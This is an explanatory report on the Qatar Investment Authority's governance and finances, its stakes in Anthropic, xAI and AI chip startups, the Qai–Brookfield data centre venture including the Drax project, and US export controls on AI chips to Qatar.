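# The Qatar Investment Authority's stakes in frontier AI labs and infrastructure

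## What is the Qatar Investment Authority, and why does it invest in AI?

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) is the sovereign wealth fund, or state-owned investment fund, of Qatar, a small Gulf monarchy whose main income comes from natural gas exports. Such funds typically seek long-term financial returns and also support national economic or strategic objectives, according to the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers. Outside estimates put QIA's assets at more than $500 billion. Since late 2024 the fund has bought stakes in xAI and Anthropic, two American developers of advanced AI models. It has also set up a national AI company, Qai, and invested in other, less well-known AI businesses.

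### How gas revenue reaches the fund

Qatar's hereditary ruler, the Amir, founded QIA by decree in 2005 to invest the state's reserves. According to QIA's *History*, the fund began investing in 2006, shifted toward direct investments in 2007 and opened a New York office in 2015. In 2020 it revised its strategy, and its chief executive announced that it would make no new investments in fossil fuels. The fund exists largely to convert gas wealth into other kinds of wealth, so investing in more gas would have added to a risk that Qatar already carries.

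A 2023 decree replaced the one that founded QIA. It gives the fund three tasks: to create long-term value for the state and future generations, to support the development of a competitive Qatari economy, and to stabilise that economy when necessary. QIA's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment®* (2025) sets out these tasks as part of a review against 24 good-practice standards for sovereign funds.

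QIA's funding comes from Qatar's budget surpluses. The Supreme Council for Economic Affairs and Investment sets the percentage of each surplus that goes to QIA, which also reinvests whatever its holdings earn. The government can withdraw money only for emergency spending, and only if the Amir decides to do so. In its 2025 assessment, QIA reported that the government had never made a withdrawal.

### Who controls it

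The Amir chairs the Supreme Council, which endorses QIA's investment policy and supervises the fund. He also appoints the board and the chief executive, a post Mohammed Saif al-Sowaidi has held since 2024. In March 2026 a decree reconstituted the board under Sheikh Bandar bin Mohammed bin Saud Al-Thani, as reported in The Peninsula's *Amir reconstitutes Board of Directors of Qatar Investment Authority* (2026). Several of its seven members hold government office, including the finance minister, Ali bin Ahmed Al Kuwari, and the minister of state for energy affairs, Saad bin Sherida Al Kaabi, according to Doha News' *Qatar Amir issues decree to reshuffle Qatar Investment Authority board* (2026). One of the board's four committees deals only with investments in the United States, the only foreign country with its own committee.

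QIA's *Governance* states that the government does not interfere in the fund's investment decisions, and that the fund decides strictly on economic and financial criteria. This is hard to reconcile with the board's power to approve major investment transactions, which gives serving ministers a vote on the largest deals. The ministers may well vote on commercial merits, as ordinary directors would, but outsiders have little means of checking because the fund publishes little about its decisions.

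### Size and disclosure

An external auditor examines QIA's accounts every year before they go to the Supreme Council. Reuters (2026), in *Qatar sets up wealth fund division for domestic investments*, notes that QIA releases no comprehensive data on its holdings. QIA does announce selected deals, and it has promised a new website, due in 2026, with information on its asset allocation and investment process.

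Every figure for the fund's total size is therefore an outside estimate. In September 2025 Bloomberg used $524 billion, which Universal Asset Owners' *Sovereign Wealth Funds* traces to the Sovereign Wealth Fund Institute, a research firm. By January 2026 Bloomberg was using $580 billion, and in September Reuters attributed the same figure to Global SWF, a different research firm. The $56 billion difference is weak evidence of growth, since the two firms may value unlisted assets differently. Universal Asset Owners reports estimates from $510 billion to $600 billion. Norway's fund, at $1.76 trillion, is about three times as large.

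### Doha Investment, the domestic division

Roughly a third of QIA's assets are companies in Qatar. On 20 September 2026 Qatar's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Abdulrahman Al Thani, announced a new QIA division, Doha Investment, to manage them. It starts with 45 state-owned enterprises, including Qatar Airways, the lender QNB and the telecoms company Ooredoo. *Qatar Investment Authority consolidates domestic portfolio* (Sergie, 2026) confirmed the next day that Qai is among the companies that moved to the division.

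A third of $580 billion is about $190 billion, but Bloomberg's *Qatar's $580 Billion Wealth Fund Said to Weigh Radical Overhaul* (2026), which drew on unnamed insiders, described domestic assets worth "tens of billions of dollars" in January. Either the plan grew or the two accounts value the companies differently. The commerce minister, Sheikh Faisal bin Thani Al Thani, said that the step had been under consideration for more than a decade. The January report partly supports him, since it shows that discussions began before the 2026 war with Iran, which has since damaged Qatar's finances.

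The move puts Qatar's AI holdings under two kinds of management. QIA's foreign stakes, including those in American AI companies, remain with the main fund. Qai now belongs to a division with an explicit mandate to build national champions. *QIA Wants a Bigger Role at Home* (Domat, 2026) reports that the prime minister chairs this division. The commerce minister, who also sits on QIA's board, runs it day to day. Qai is therefore much closer to the government than the main fund is when it buys shares abroad.

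QIA also invests to attract technology businesses to Doha. Its Fund of Funds programme backs venture capital firms that open offices there. QIA and Qatar Development Bank now also offer fund managers and start-ups computing power from Qai (QIA, 2026).

### The $500 billion pledge and the war

In 2025 Qatar pledged that QIA would invest $500 billion in the United States over ten years, nearly as much as the fund's total assets. Spread evenly, that is $50 billion a year, far more than QIA has been seen to invest in any year. Global SWF counted $16.6 billion of QIA investments worldwide in 2025, according to EnterpriseAM, and $10.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Domat. QIA would have to triple its 2025 pace to meet the pledge, even if it invested only in the United States. The pledge may include purchases that a count of deals misses, such as listed shares, which would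 narrow the gap by an unknown amount.

Some of QIA's first large investments under its $500 billion US pledge were in AI. Bloomberg's *Blue Owl, xAI Bets Boost Qatar Fund's $500 Billion US Pledge* (2025) treated the Anthropic and xAI investments, and a data centre venture with the asset manager Blue Owl, as signs that QIA was acting quickly on the pledge.

Al-Sowaidi explained the strategy at a CNN event in Doha in October 2026, as Varghese (2026) reported in *QIA maintains investment pace, looks at long-term opportunities, says CEO*. He tied the pledge to the scale of the American market: about a quarter of world output, a large share of the financial assets open to investors, and a wide choice of opportunities from public shares to private credit and technology. The fund plans to expand its New York office to 40 or 45 people within three years. The additional capital would come from Qatar's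 growing production of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid for shipping. Al-Sowaidi acknowledged that a long regional conflict could raise risks across financial markets through inflation, logistics and infrastructure, but said the conflict had not changed the fund's pace of investment.

Qatar's gas revenue had fallen sharply by then. Iranian strikes had knocked out 17% of the country's LNG production capacity, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Gulf, had blocked exports. Domat puts oil and gas revenue at about $240 million in the second quarter of 2026, down from $9.3 billion a year earlier. In June the state recorded a $5.9 billion budget deficit, its widest in a decade. In late October, Gnana (2026) reported in *QatarEnergy turns to US LNG with Woodside deal as Hormuz force majeure drags on* that force majeure, which legally releases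 a supplier from deliveries it cannot make, still applied to Qatari gas.

While Qatar runs a deficit, it has no surplus to transfer to QIA. Unless exports recover, QIA will have to fund new purchases from the returns on its existing holdings or by selling some of them. The government could even withdraw money from QIA. In April the finance minister said that Qatar could go six months without drawing on the fund. That period has passed, though the government still has a fiscal stability fund, central bank reserves and the option of borrowing.

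QIA has continued investing so far. The 2026 count implies a yearly rate of nearly $14 billion, about a sixth below 2025. A few large deals could close that gap, so the figures are consistent with al-Sowaidi's statement but don't strongly support it. In September QIA also signed a $20 billion partnership with the bank JPMorgan Chase, $5 billion of it for mid-sized American companies.

### AI companies outside the frontier labs

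A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic or xAI. QIA's other AI holdings are mostly private companies too, and it buys into them through funding rounds, in which a private company sells new shares. Each round is usually labelled by a letter. The post-money valuation is the company's value just after a round, including the new money. Dilution is the fall in an existing holder's percentage of the company when it issues new shares.

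QIA began investing in AI through business software. In November 2023 QIA (2023) announced its first investment in Databricks, whose platform helps companies manage their data and build AI applications. In January 2025 QIA (2025) led a round for Instabase, which makes software for extracting information from business documents, and declared an interest in companies "across the AI stack", the layers of technology from chips up to applications. The round valued Instabase at $1.24 billion, down from an earlier $2 billion, according to McKay's *Instabase Secures $100M in Series D Amid Valuation Reset*. Days later QIA (2025) announced a second investment in Databricks. An article that Bumfrey (2025) reposted also lists holdings from this period in Cresta, which automates customer service, and Applied Intuition, which supplies technology for autonomous cars and drones. PE Insights' *Blue Owl deal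 cements Qatar fund's $500bn commitment to US market* also names Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company.

Since late 2025 the fund has moved toward hardware, especially hardware for inference, which means running trained AI models. It joined a funding round for the chip company d-Matrix in November 2025 (QIA, 2025). In February 2026 it invested in Positron AI, which hopes to compete with Nvidia, the dominant chip maker, on energy efficiency (Bloomberg, *AI Chip Startup Raises $230 Million From Arm Holdings, Qatar*, 2026). It invested in Positron again in September (QIA, 2026).

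The largest of these hardware rounds was for SambaNova, which sells chips and complete systems for inference. QIA took part in February 2026 and again in July. Between the two rounds, the company's valuation rose from $2 billion to $11 billion, according to Gulf Times' *QIA participates in SambaNova's $1bn Series E funding round* (2026). On its website, QIA (2026) calls the July round Series F rather than Series E.

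The fund has also invested in robotics. In February 2026, it joined a funding round for Apptronik, a Texan maker of humanoid robots for factories and warehouses (QIA, 2026). The round tripled the company's valuation from a year earlier, according to figures in Bloomberg's *Humanoid Firm Apptronik Triples Valuation to Over $5.5 Billion* (2026).

The announcements give the size of each round but not how much QIA contributed. The stated size can also include debt, which gives no ownership. QIA described the January 2025 Databricks deal as a $15 billion round, whereas Databricks (2025) separated $10 billion of shares from $5.25 billion of debt. Dividing the money raised by the valuation gives the largest percentage that all the investors in a round, including QIA, can have bought together.

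| Company | Date | Whole round | Valuation | Ceiling for all investors in the round | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks | January 2025 | $10 billion | $62 billion | 16% | Databricks |
| Instabase | January 2025 | $100 million | $1.24 billion | 8% | McKay |
| d-Matrix | November 2025 | $275 million | $2 billion | 14% | QIA |
| Positron AI | February 2026 | $230 million | over $1 billion | 23% | Bloomberg |
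| Apptronik | February 2026 | $520 million | over $5.5 billion | 9% | Bloomberg |
| SambaNova | July 2026 | $1 billion | $11 billion | 9% | Gulf Times |
| Positron AI | September 2026 | $875 million | $5 billion | 18% | QIA |

QIA shared each of these rounds with other investors, often ten or more, so its own purchases were probably a small fraction of the ceilings. Stakes it bought earlier add to these purchases, but new shares dilute them. Suppose an investor held 2% of Positron after the February round and bought nothing in September. If the $5 billion valuation includes the new money, the new shares made up 17.5% of the company and the investor's stake fell to 1.65%. Its value would still have risen from about $20 million to about $82 million. QIA bought in both rounds, so it may have kept its percentage or raised it.

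QIA gives commercial reasons for these purchases. It expects demand for AI to grow for years, and it can wait longer for a return than most investors. Its domestic mandate is another motive, because a company it backs may bring business to the Gulf. Instabase was entering the Middle Eastern market when QIA invested, and Ping Wu, the chief executive of Cresta, credits QIA with helping him meet more of the region's investors at a Doha event.

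QIA describes itself as an engaged and active shareholder that uses its votes and typically seeks representation at shareholder meetings where its investment is significant. But Wu said that QIA's staff had shown little interest in interfering with his business, and called the fund "patient, permanent capital". As a chief executive, he has good reason to speak well of a rich shareholder, and his customer-service company gives a state few reasons to interfere.

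## What does Qatar own in Anthropic and xAI?

QIA owns a minority stake in Anthropic, built up over three funding rounds in 2025 and 2026. It also invested in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and those shares became shares in Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, when SpaceX took over xAI in 2026. Both Anthropic and SpaceX have since listed on the stock market. The announcements of these rounds name QIA but omit how much it paid, so the size of each stake can only be estimated or given an upper limit.

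### Three rounds in Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised $13 billion in its Series F in September 2025, at a post-money valuation of $183 billion. Anthropic (2025) listed QIA as one of 19 "significant investors", a group that included BlackRock, Blackstone and GIC, one of Singapore's state funds, but did not give the size of QIA's investment. QIA (2025), a statement published the same day, did not give it either. Until then Anthropic had ignored Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told staff about the change in a memo that July.

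"Significant" has no fixed meaning in such a list. Three more firms (ICONIQ, Fidelity and Lightspeed) led the round, bringing the number of named investors to 22. If they had split the round equally, each would have invested about $590 million. QIA probably invested less than that, because lead investors usually buy more than the others and unnamed investors may also have taken part. QIA could still have been one of the larger buyers, since nothing published rules out a very uneven split. All the investors in the round together bought about 7% of the company.

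QIA invested again in the $30 billion Series G of February 2026, and then in the $65 billion Series H, which Anthropic announced on 28 May at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. Darasha, who reported QIA's part in Series H for Zawya, does not say how much the fund invested in either round. QIA participated in Series H but did not co-lead it, as GIC did. By then, Anthropic's backers also included sovereign funds from Singapore and from Abu Dhabi, another Gulf investor (Fortune, 2026).

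### What dilution does to an early investment

Anthropic's valuation rose more than fivefold between Series F and Series H, but the value of a Series F investment rose by less, because each new valuation includes the money that new investors have just paid in, and that part belongs to them.

This example follows a hypothetical investor who put $100 million into Series F and bought nothing afterwards. It uses a post-money valuation of $380 billion for Series G and assumes that Anthropic issued no other shares between the rounds.

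| Round | New money | Post-money valuation | Investor's stake | Value of stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion | 0.0546% | $100 million |
| Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | 0.0503% | $191 million |
| Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion | 0.0469% | $453 million |

In Series G, existing shareholders kept $350 billion of the $380 billion valuation, so the investor's percentage was multiplied by 350/380. In Series H, they kept $900 billion of the $965 billion. Multiplying $100 million by 350/183 and then by 900/380 gives $453 million. Using only the rise in valuation, from $183 billion to $965 billion, would give $527 million.

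The real figure would be somewhat lower, because Anthropic also issues shares to its staff. QIA, however, bought in all three rounds, which made up for some or all of its dilution. By the same arithmetic, everyone who bought in the three rounds, including QIA, together held at most about 20% of Anthropic after Series H, even if none of them had sold.

### The listing and the 5% threshold

Anthropic set the price of its public offering at $83 a share on the evening of 18 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares in the offering. At the same time, seven technology companies bought another 313 million shares privately for $26 billion: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip maker TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). QIA was therefore not a buyer in the private sale. It may have bought shares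 in the public offering, but companies do not normally disclose who receives shares in one.

The listing diluted earlier investors again. Anthropic issued about 1.42 billion new shares in the two sales, out of roughly 13.4 billion outstanding afterwards, so an earlier investor that bought none of them had its percentage stake fall by about a tenth.

The listing's effect on the value of the hypothetical stake is harder to determine, because it depends on which shares the $965 billion Series H valuation counted. At $83, the 13.4 billion outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, but Fortune valued the company at $1.5 trillion at the same price (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). The larger figure presumably includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as those under employee stock options. If the Series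 H valuation covered only issued shares, the hypothetical $453 million stake grew to about $465 million at the listing price. If it also covered promised shares, as is usual for private companies, the stake grew to about $655 million.

A company that lists in the United States must publish a prospectus that names each investor known to own more than 5% of any class of voting shares. Investors below that threshold can be left out. Anthropic has about 7.73 billion shares of its voting class, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), so 5% is about 386 million shares, worth $32 billion at the listing price. A very large investor could therefore go unnamed. The venture capital firms Menlo and Lightspeed, for example, each held about $25 billion of shares at the end of the first week of trading (Dina, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*,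 2026), which is less than 4% of the voting class.

QIA is very unlikely to own $32 billion of Anthropic. To build a stake that large from Series F alone, it would have had to supply $5 billion to $7 billion of a $13 billion round that it did not lead. If it had invested equally in each of the three rounds, it would have needed $8 billion to $12 billion in total. Global SWF counted only about $27 billion across all QIA investments worldwide for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026. A stake worth a few billion dollars fits the evidence much better, though this is an inference and the true figure could be well under a billion.

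So QIA's absence from a table of principal holders would be equally consistent with a stake of $300 million and one of $10 billion.

### Share classes and votes

Most of a shareholder's rights at Anthropic depend on the class of share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary version of the prospectus, describes five classes, only two of which carry a claim on the company's profits. Class A shares have one vote each. Class N shares have the same economic rights but no vote, except where the law requires one. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unrelated buyer.

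Anthropic states that the holders of Class N are "primarily strategic business partners". The main examples are Amazon and Google, which hold 14.6% and 13.4% of the company according to Lichtenberg, all of it in Class N. QIA is a financial investor, not a supplier or distributor, so it more likely holds Class A. But "primarily" allows for exceptions, and some of QIA's shares could be non-voting. The 5% rule would not apply to those shares because it covers only voting shares.

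The other three classes carry votes or appointment rights and no claim on profits:

- Class F is a single share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, however many other shares exist. It belongs to a company whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Amodei.
- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It gives the trust the right to elect and remove a majority of the board.
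- Class E goes to employees other than the founders, who can vote only on certain limited matters.

(Class A makes up the remaining 49.9% of the general vote.)

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains, based on the final prospectus, that the trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. The founders' single share carries a majority in that vote, so they would win even if every Class A shareholder voted against them.

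QIA's votes are a small part of that 49.9%, so any influence Qatar has with Anthropic doesn't come from voting shares. An investor with $1 billion of Class A shares at the listing price has about 0.16% of the class and 0.08% of the general vote. Even at the 5% threshold, with $32 billion of shares, QIA would have about 2.5% of the general vote.

### When QIA can sell

Early investors in a newly listed company usually agree not to sell for a set period, called a lock-up, to avoid flooding the market. MarketWatch reports that lock-ups and similar agreements at Anthropic cover about 15.5 billion shares. That is more than the number outstanding because it includes shares that options and convertible notes could still create. Because the agreements cover so many shares, they almost certainly include QIA's holding from the three private rounds.

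The restrictions on selling shares end in stages. Some current and former staff could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. The first wider release of Class A and Class N shares is on 15 December 2026, when up to 303 million can be sold. Three more releases follow by 2 February 2027, bringing the total for the four to about 1.3 billion shares. Another 1.7 billion can be sold shortly after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. The rest are released in steps over the next year, roughly every two weeks after each set of quarterly results.

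This timetable matters to Qatar because of its lost gas revenue. If QIA needs cash, a listed stake that has multiplied in value is an obvious thing to sell, whereas shares in a private company can take months to sell. But QIA can't easily sell the stake yet, and the price it would get is uncertain. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $97.17. In a MarketWatch column that put them at $88.30 a day later, the fund manager Michael Kramer argues that newly released shares could push the price down further. That depends on how many holders want to sell, and QIA describes itself as a long-term investor.

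### From Twitter to SpaceX

QIA backed Musk before it backed any frontier lab. In May 2022, Musk's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission listed $375 million from Qatar Holding, a QIA subsidiary, toward his purchase that year of Twitter (now X). No comparable figure is available for QIA's later investments in Musk's AI business.

xAI named QIA as one of the investors in its $6 billion Series C in December 2024. The two holdings came together in March 2025, when xAI took over X and paid for it in xAI shares. Anyone who had backed the Twitter purchase and kept the shares, as QIA may have done, now owned part of an AI company.

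The next round is less clear. Bloomberg's *Musk's XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (September 2025) reported that xAI had raised more than $10 billion from investors including QIA, Valor Capital and Kingdom Holding, the company of the Saudi prince Al Waleed bin Talal. Its source for this was one unnamed person. Musk called the news fake and wrote on X that xAI was not raising any capital.

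xAI then announced a $20 billion Series E on 6 January 2026 and named QIA as an investor itself. The round had a target of $15 billion, according to Reuters' *QIA, others back xAI in $20b upsized Series E funding round*. When the agency asked for comment, xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies". Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) adds that the financing had been in the works for months, so some of the money reported in September may be part of the January total. Adding the two rounds together could count the same investment twice.

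The announcement also did not separate shares from debt or disclose what each investor paid. Bloomberg had reported that Nvidia planned to contribute up to $2 billion. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, also took part. Even if the full $20 billion bought shares, the investors together got less than a tenth of xAI.

In February 2026 SpaceX announced that it was taking over xAI. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. xAI's shareholders received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each of their own, which together gave them a fifth of the combined company. By June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) was describing SpaceX as xAI's owner.

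SpaceX listed that same month, raising $75 billion at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The listing was the largest stock market debut on record until Anthropic's. If SpaceX issued no other shares between the merger and the listing, a holding worth $100 million at the merger was worth $141 million at the listing price, or $135 million if the $1.765 trillion includes the money raised.

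QIA's own holding in SpaceX can't be calculated, because the only known amount is the $375 million for Twitter and the fund may have sold shares since. The 5% threshold is even less useful here than at Anthropic, because 5% of SpaceX was worth about $88 billion at the listing, or 15% of QIA's estimated assets.

The merger also changed what Qatar's money is invested in. An investor with 1% of xAI received 0.2% of the combined company, most of whose value was in rockets and satellites. QIA therefore has a smaller claim on xAI's models than it had in January 2026, and it received a share of a space business in exchange. Its Anthropic shares are still an investment only in a frontier lab.

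## What are Qatar and Brookfield building, and can they get the chips?

Besides buying shares in AI developers, Qatar wants to own some of the data centres and chips that AI runs on. It is doing this through Qai, QIA's national AI company. In December 2025 Qai and the asset manager Brookfield announced a $20 billion joint venture. The venture's largest known project is a planned data centre in northern England, which does not yet have planning permission or a customer. In Qatar, Qai is installing chips in another company's building. Qatar needs American approval to buy advanced AI chips, and in November 2026 the United States agreed to authorise up to 300,000 of them through 2028.

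### What Qai does and who runs it

Qatar launched Qai on 8 December 2025. The State of Qatar's *Qatar launches Qai to power its global AI ambitions* gives the company a mandate to develop, operate and invest in AI infrastructure and systems in Qatar and abroad, and to provide access to high-performance computing. Qai's chairman, Abdulla Al-Misnad, said in Qatar News Agency's *Qai Chairman to QNA* (2025) that the company would also turn Qatari innovations into products ready for widespread use.

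Unlike G42 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Humain in Saudi Arabia, the two larger state-backed AI companies in the Gulf, Qai does not plan to build its own large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude and other chatbots. It will evaluate and sell existing models and work with newer technology such as autonomous agents, according to PYMNTS's *Qatar Launches National AI Firm as Gulf Tech Investments Ramp Up*. Qai is therefore more likely to buy from the frontier labs or rent infrastructure to them than to compete with them.

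When Qai launched, Al-Misnad headed the prime minister's executive office and sat on QIA's advisory board, according to Middle East AI News' *Brookfield, Qai form $20B AI infrastructure venture*. He has since also become managing director. If Al-Misnad still has his government post, the prime minister oversees Qai both through its chairman and as head of QIA's domestic division, Doha Investment.

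Qai also has a research partnership with Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Doha. Most of the work will go through the university's Qatar Computing Research Institute and will concern trust in AI. The partners want to test the results in practice and then sell them, but they have not announced a budget.

### What the $20 billion consists of

Brookfield (2025) announced the joint venture on 9 December, the day after Qai's launch. The venture will invest in Qatar and in "select international markets". Both partners will contribute capital and operating expertise, and the Qatari government will support investment in skills and suppliers. Brookfield did not say how much each partner would pay, over how many years, or how much of the $20 billion they would borrow.

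Brookfield manages over $1 trillion, most of it for clients such as pension funds and insurers. It plans to invest in the venture through its Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Fund. This is a $10 billion fund, and Brookfield had secured $5 billion in commitments when it launched the fund in November 2025 with Nvidia and Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund, according to Middle East AI News. Descriptions of the fund often confuse its size with the $100 billion in total investment that Brookfield hopes to mobilise through its whole AI infrastructure programme. Most of that $100 billion would have to come from co-investors and lenders.

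The venture with Qai is thus twice the size of the fund that is supposed to finance Brookfield's part of it. Data centre developers usually borrow much of what they spend, so the $20 billion is probably a target for the total cost of the projects, including debt. If lenders provided 60% and the partners split the rest equally, Qai would pay $4 billion over the life of the venture. Without debt, it would pay $10 billion, which is well over half of what QIA invested worldwide in 2025, according to Global SWF.

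The partners have named only one facility in Qatar, an "Integrated Compute Center", which they expect to give the region more access to high-performance computing. Brookfield's announcement does not include its site, capacity, cost or opening date.

### What Qai has installed in Qatar

In October 2026 Qai announced its one known deployment in Qatar, which does not depend on the Brookfield venture. MEEZA, a Qatari data centre operator, is to house Qai's GPUs (the processors that train and run AI models), supply the power and run the equipment. The customers are businesses that want to use AI while keeping their data under Qatari law, according to Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026).

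The companies call this an initial deployment and have not said how many chips it involves. Qai's chief operating officer, Saad Sabah al-Kuwari, said renting space let the company start serving customers quickly. He also said Qai had been able to install the most advanced chips "compatible with the data centre infrastructure". That may mean the building can't support the newest hardware, which needs more power and cooling than most existing data centres provide.

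Another Qatari company, Syntys, already sells AI cloud services, backed by a $1 billion investment, according to Analysys Mason's *Accelerated investment in AI data centres in the GCC region*. Syntys is a subsidiary of the telecoms company Ooredoo, which, like Qai, is part of QIA's Doha Investment division. That division now oversees two providers of AI computing.

### The Drax project

Drax Power Station in North Yorkshire, Britain's largest, burns wood pellets. Its owner, Drax, wants a new use for the site. In a stock exchange filing on 3 November 2026, *Strategic partnership for GW-scale data centre*, the company announced a plan to build an AI data centre there with Brookfield and Radiant.

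Radiant is Brookfield's AI infrastructure company and the second investment by Brookfield's AI fund, according to BusinessCloud. Early in 2026 it merged with Ori, a British start-up whose software runs AI cloud services. Reuters' *Brookfield's new AI unit Radiant valued at $1.3 billion after merger* (2026) reported the deal, citing unnamed sources. Radiant's work at Drax includes finding the main customers before construction starts.

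The first phase would cost £2.5 billion, open in early 2028 and have up to 100 megawatts (MW) of capacity. The whole site could eventually exceed 1,000 MW, and Brookfield estimates that the total investment, including chips, could pass £20 billion ($26.8 billion). Stan (2026) reports in *Drax plans a £20B AI data centre at Britain’s largest power station* that the money would come through the Brookfield–Qai venture.

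At that exchange rate, the first phase would cost about $33 million per megawatt. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, implies a similar cost of $38 million per megawatt for a 1 GW data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi. A building without chips would cost much less, so the £2.5 billion probably includes them.

None of this money is certain to be spent. Drax's *Enabling the UK's digital future* lists what the first phase still needs:

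- planning permission, along with regulatory and grid approvals
- an acceptable tenant
- commercial agreements between the partners
- a final investment decision by each of them

The later phases face another obstacle. The first phase would use electricity from the national grid, but the second, planned for 2028 to 2031, would take it directly from Drax's generators, which will receive a public subsidy from April 2027 to March 2031. The subsidy contract lets Drax ask to send up to 500 MW to a data centre. The government and the Low Carbon Contracts Company, which manages such contracts, would then judge the request on value for consumers, energy security and sustainability. The plant's emissions may make approval harder. Stan notes that analysts call the plant Britain's largest emitter of carbon dioxide.

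Qai's role is to supply capital. Drax signed its agreement with Brookfield and Radiant. It names them as the partners who will develop and operate the data centre, and its description of the project does not mention Qai. In Doha, The Peninsula's *Qai builds strong global AI partnerships through major UK data centre project* (2026) presents the Drax project as part of Qai's own expansion in Britain. Both descriptions can be true, because a company that finances a data centre may own much of it without running it.

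How much Qai would pay is unknown. The first phase would use about $3.4 billion, or 17% of the venture's $20 billion. The full site would cost more than $20 billion, so the partners would need to enlarge the venture or bring in other investors. They would also have nothing left to spend in Qatar, which was supposed to be the venture's main market.

### The Blue Owl venture

QIA's main fund also invests in data centres separately from Qai. In September 2025, it committed about $1 billion in new equity to a venture with Blue Owl, Bloomberg reported. This is much smaller than the Brookfield total but easier to interpret, because it is QIA's own money and excludes debt. It equals about 6% of QIA's investments in 2025. Unlike a data centre in Yorkshire or Doha, it also counts toward the $500 billion US pledge.

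### What Trump's Gulf tour produced for Qatar

President Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in May 2025. In Doha, the US and Qatar announced an economic partnership that the White House valued at $1.2 trillion or more. The deals the White House listed totalled $243.5 billion, about a fifth of that. Most of this was for projects by the engineering company Parsons (up to $97 billion) and Boeing aircraft for Qatar Airways ($96 billion). Another $38 billion was for possible defence investments.

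No item on the list was for AI chips or data centres. The closest was a joint venture worth up to $1 billion between Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, and Al Rabban Capital of Qatar. The UAE, by contrast, reached an agreement that month to buy up to 500,000 advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. Press reports at the time described this as a yearly allowance.

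### Export controls before and after the tour

US export controls restrict which countries and buyers may receive advanced AI chips. From late 2023, companies needed a licence to sell such chips to Qatar, the UAE or Saudi Arabia. In practice, Washington blocked large sales to the Gulf because it feared the chips would reach China, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration also issued a rule that would have capped how much AI computing power most countries, including Qatar, could buy. The Trump administration dropped this rule in the week of the Gulf tour, just before companies had to comply.

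The change in May 2025 made little difference to Qatar because the older licence requirement remained. When Qai launched that December, it still needed licences for the best chips from Nvidia or AMD. In January 2026 Qatar joined Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on the security of technology supply chains.

The big change came on 23 November 2026, when the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 100,000 advanced chips to Qai and up to 200,000 to American-operated data centres in Qatar (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the department's term for advanced AI. The department linked the agreement to the economic partnership of May 2025.

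The agreement has security conditions. Rules on physical access are meant to keep chips from being stolen or smuggled. Rules on remote access exist because a Chinese company can rent computing power over the internet without possessing a chip. Data centres must also check who their customers are. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance, but the detailed terms are not public.

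A week earlier, the department had issued a broader rule on the same problem. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies in restricted countries, above all China. The rule takes effect after 90 days, in mid-February 2027, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as a large increase in scrutiny of third-party data centres. Qai sells computing power to other businesses, so it has a strong reason to turn away Chinese customers.

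### How Qatar's access compares with its neighbours'

The UAE and Saudi Arabia received their first approvals a year before Qatar. In October 2025 the United States licensed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for the UAE, after the Emiratis made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in America, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). Those chips were for American companies operating there. The U.S. Department of Commerce approved chips for G42 and Humain the next month, in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, describes these approvals as part of a policy of "Compute Diplomacy" that took firm shape after Trump's tour.

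In July 2026 the United States went further and let the UAE government and approved companies buy AI chips without a licence. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists G42 among the approved companies, along with American companies in the UAE such as Amazon, Apple and xAI.

| Date | Recipient | Number of chips | Kind of permission |
|---|---|---|---|
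| May 2025 | UAE | up to 500,000 | Agreement between governments; licences still needed |
| November 2025 | G42 (UAE) | up to 35,000 | Export approval |
| November 2025 | Humain (Saudi Arabia) | up to 35,000 | Export approval |
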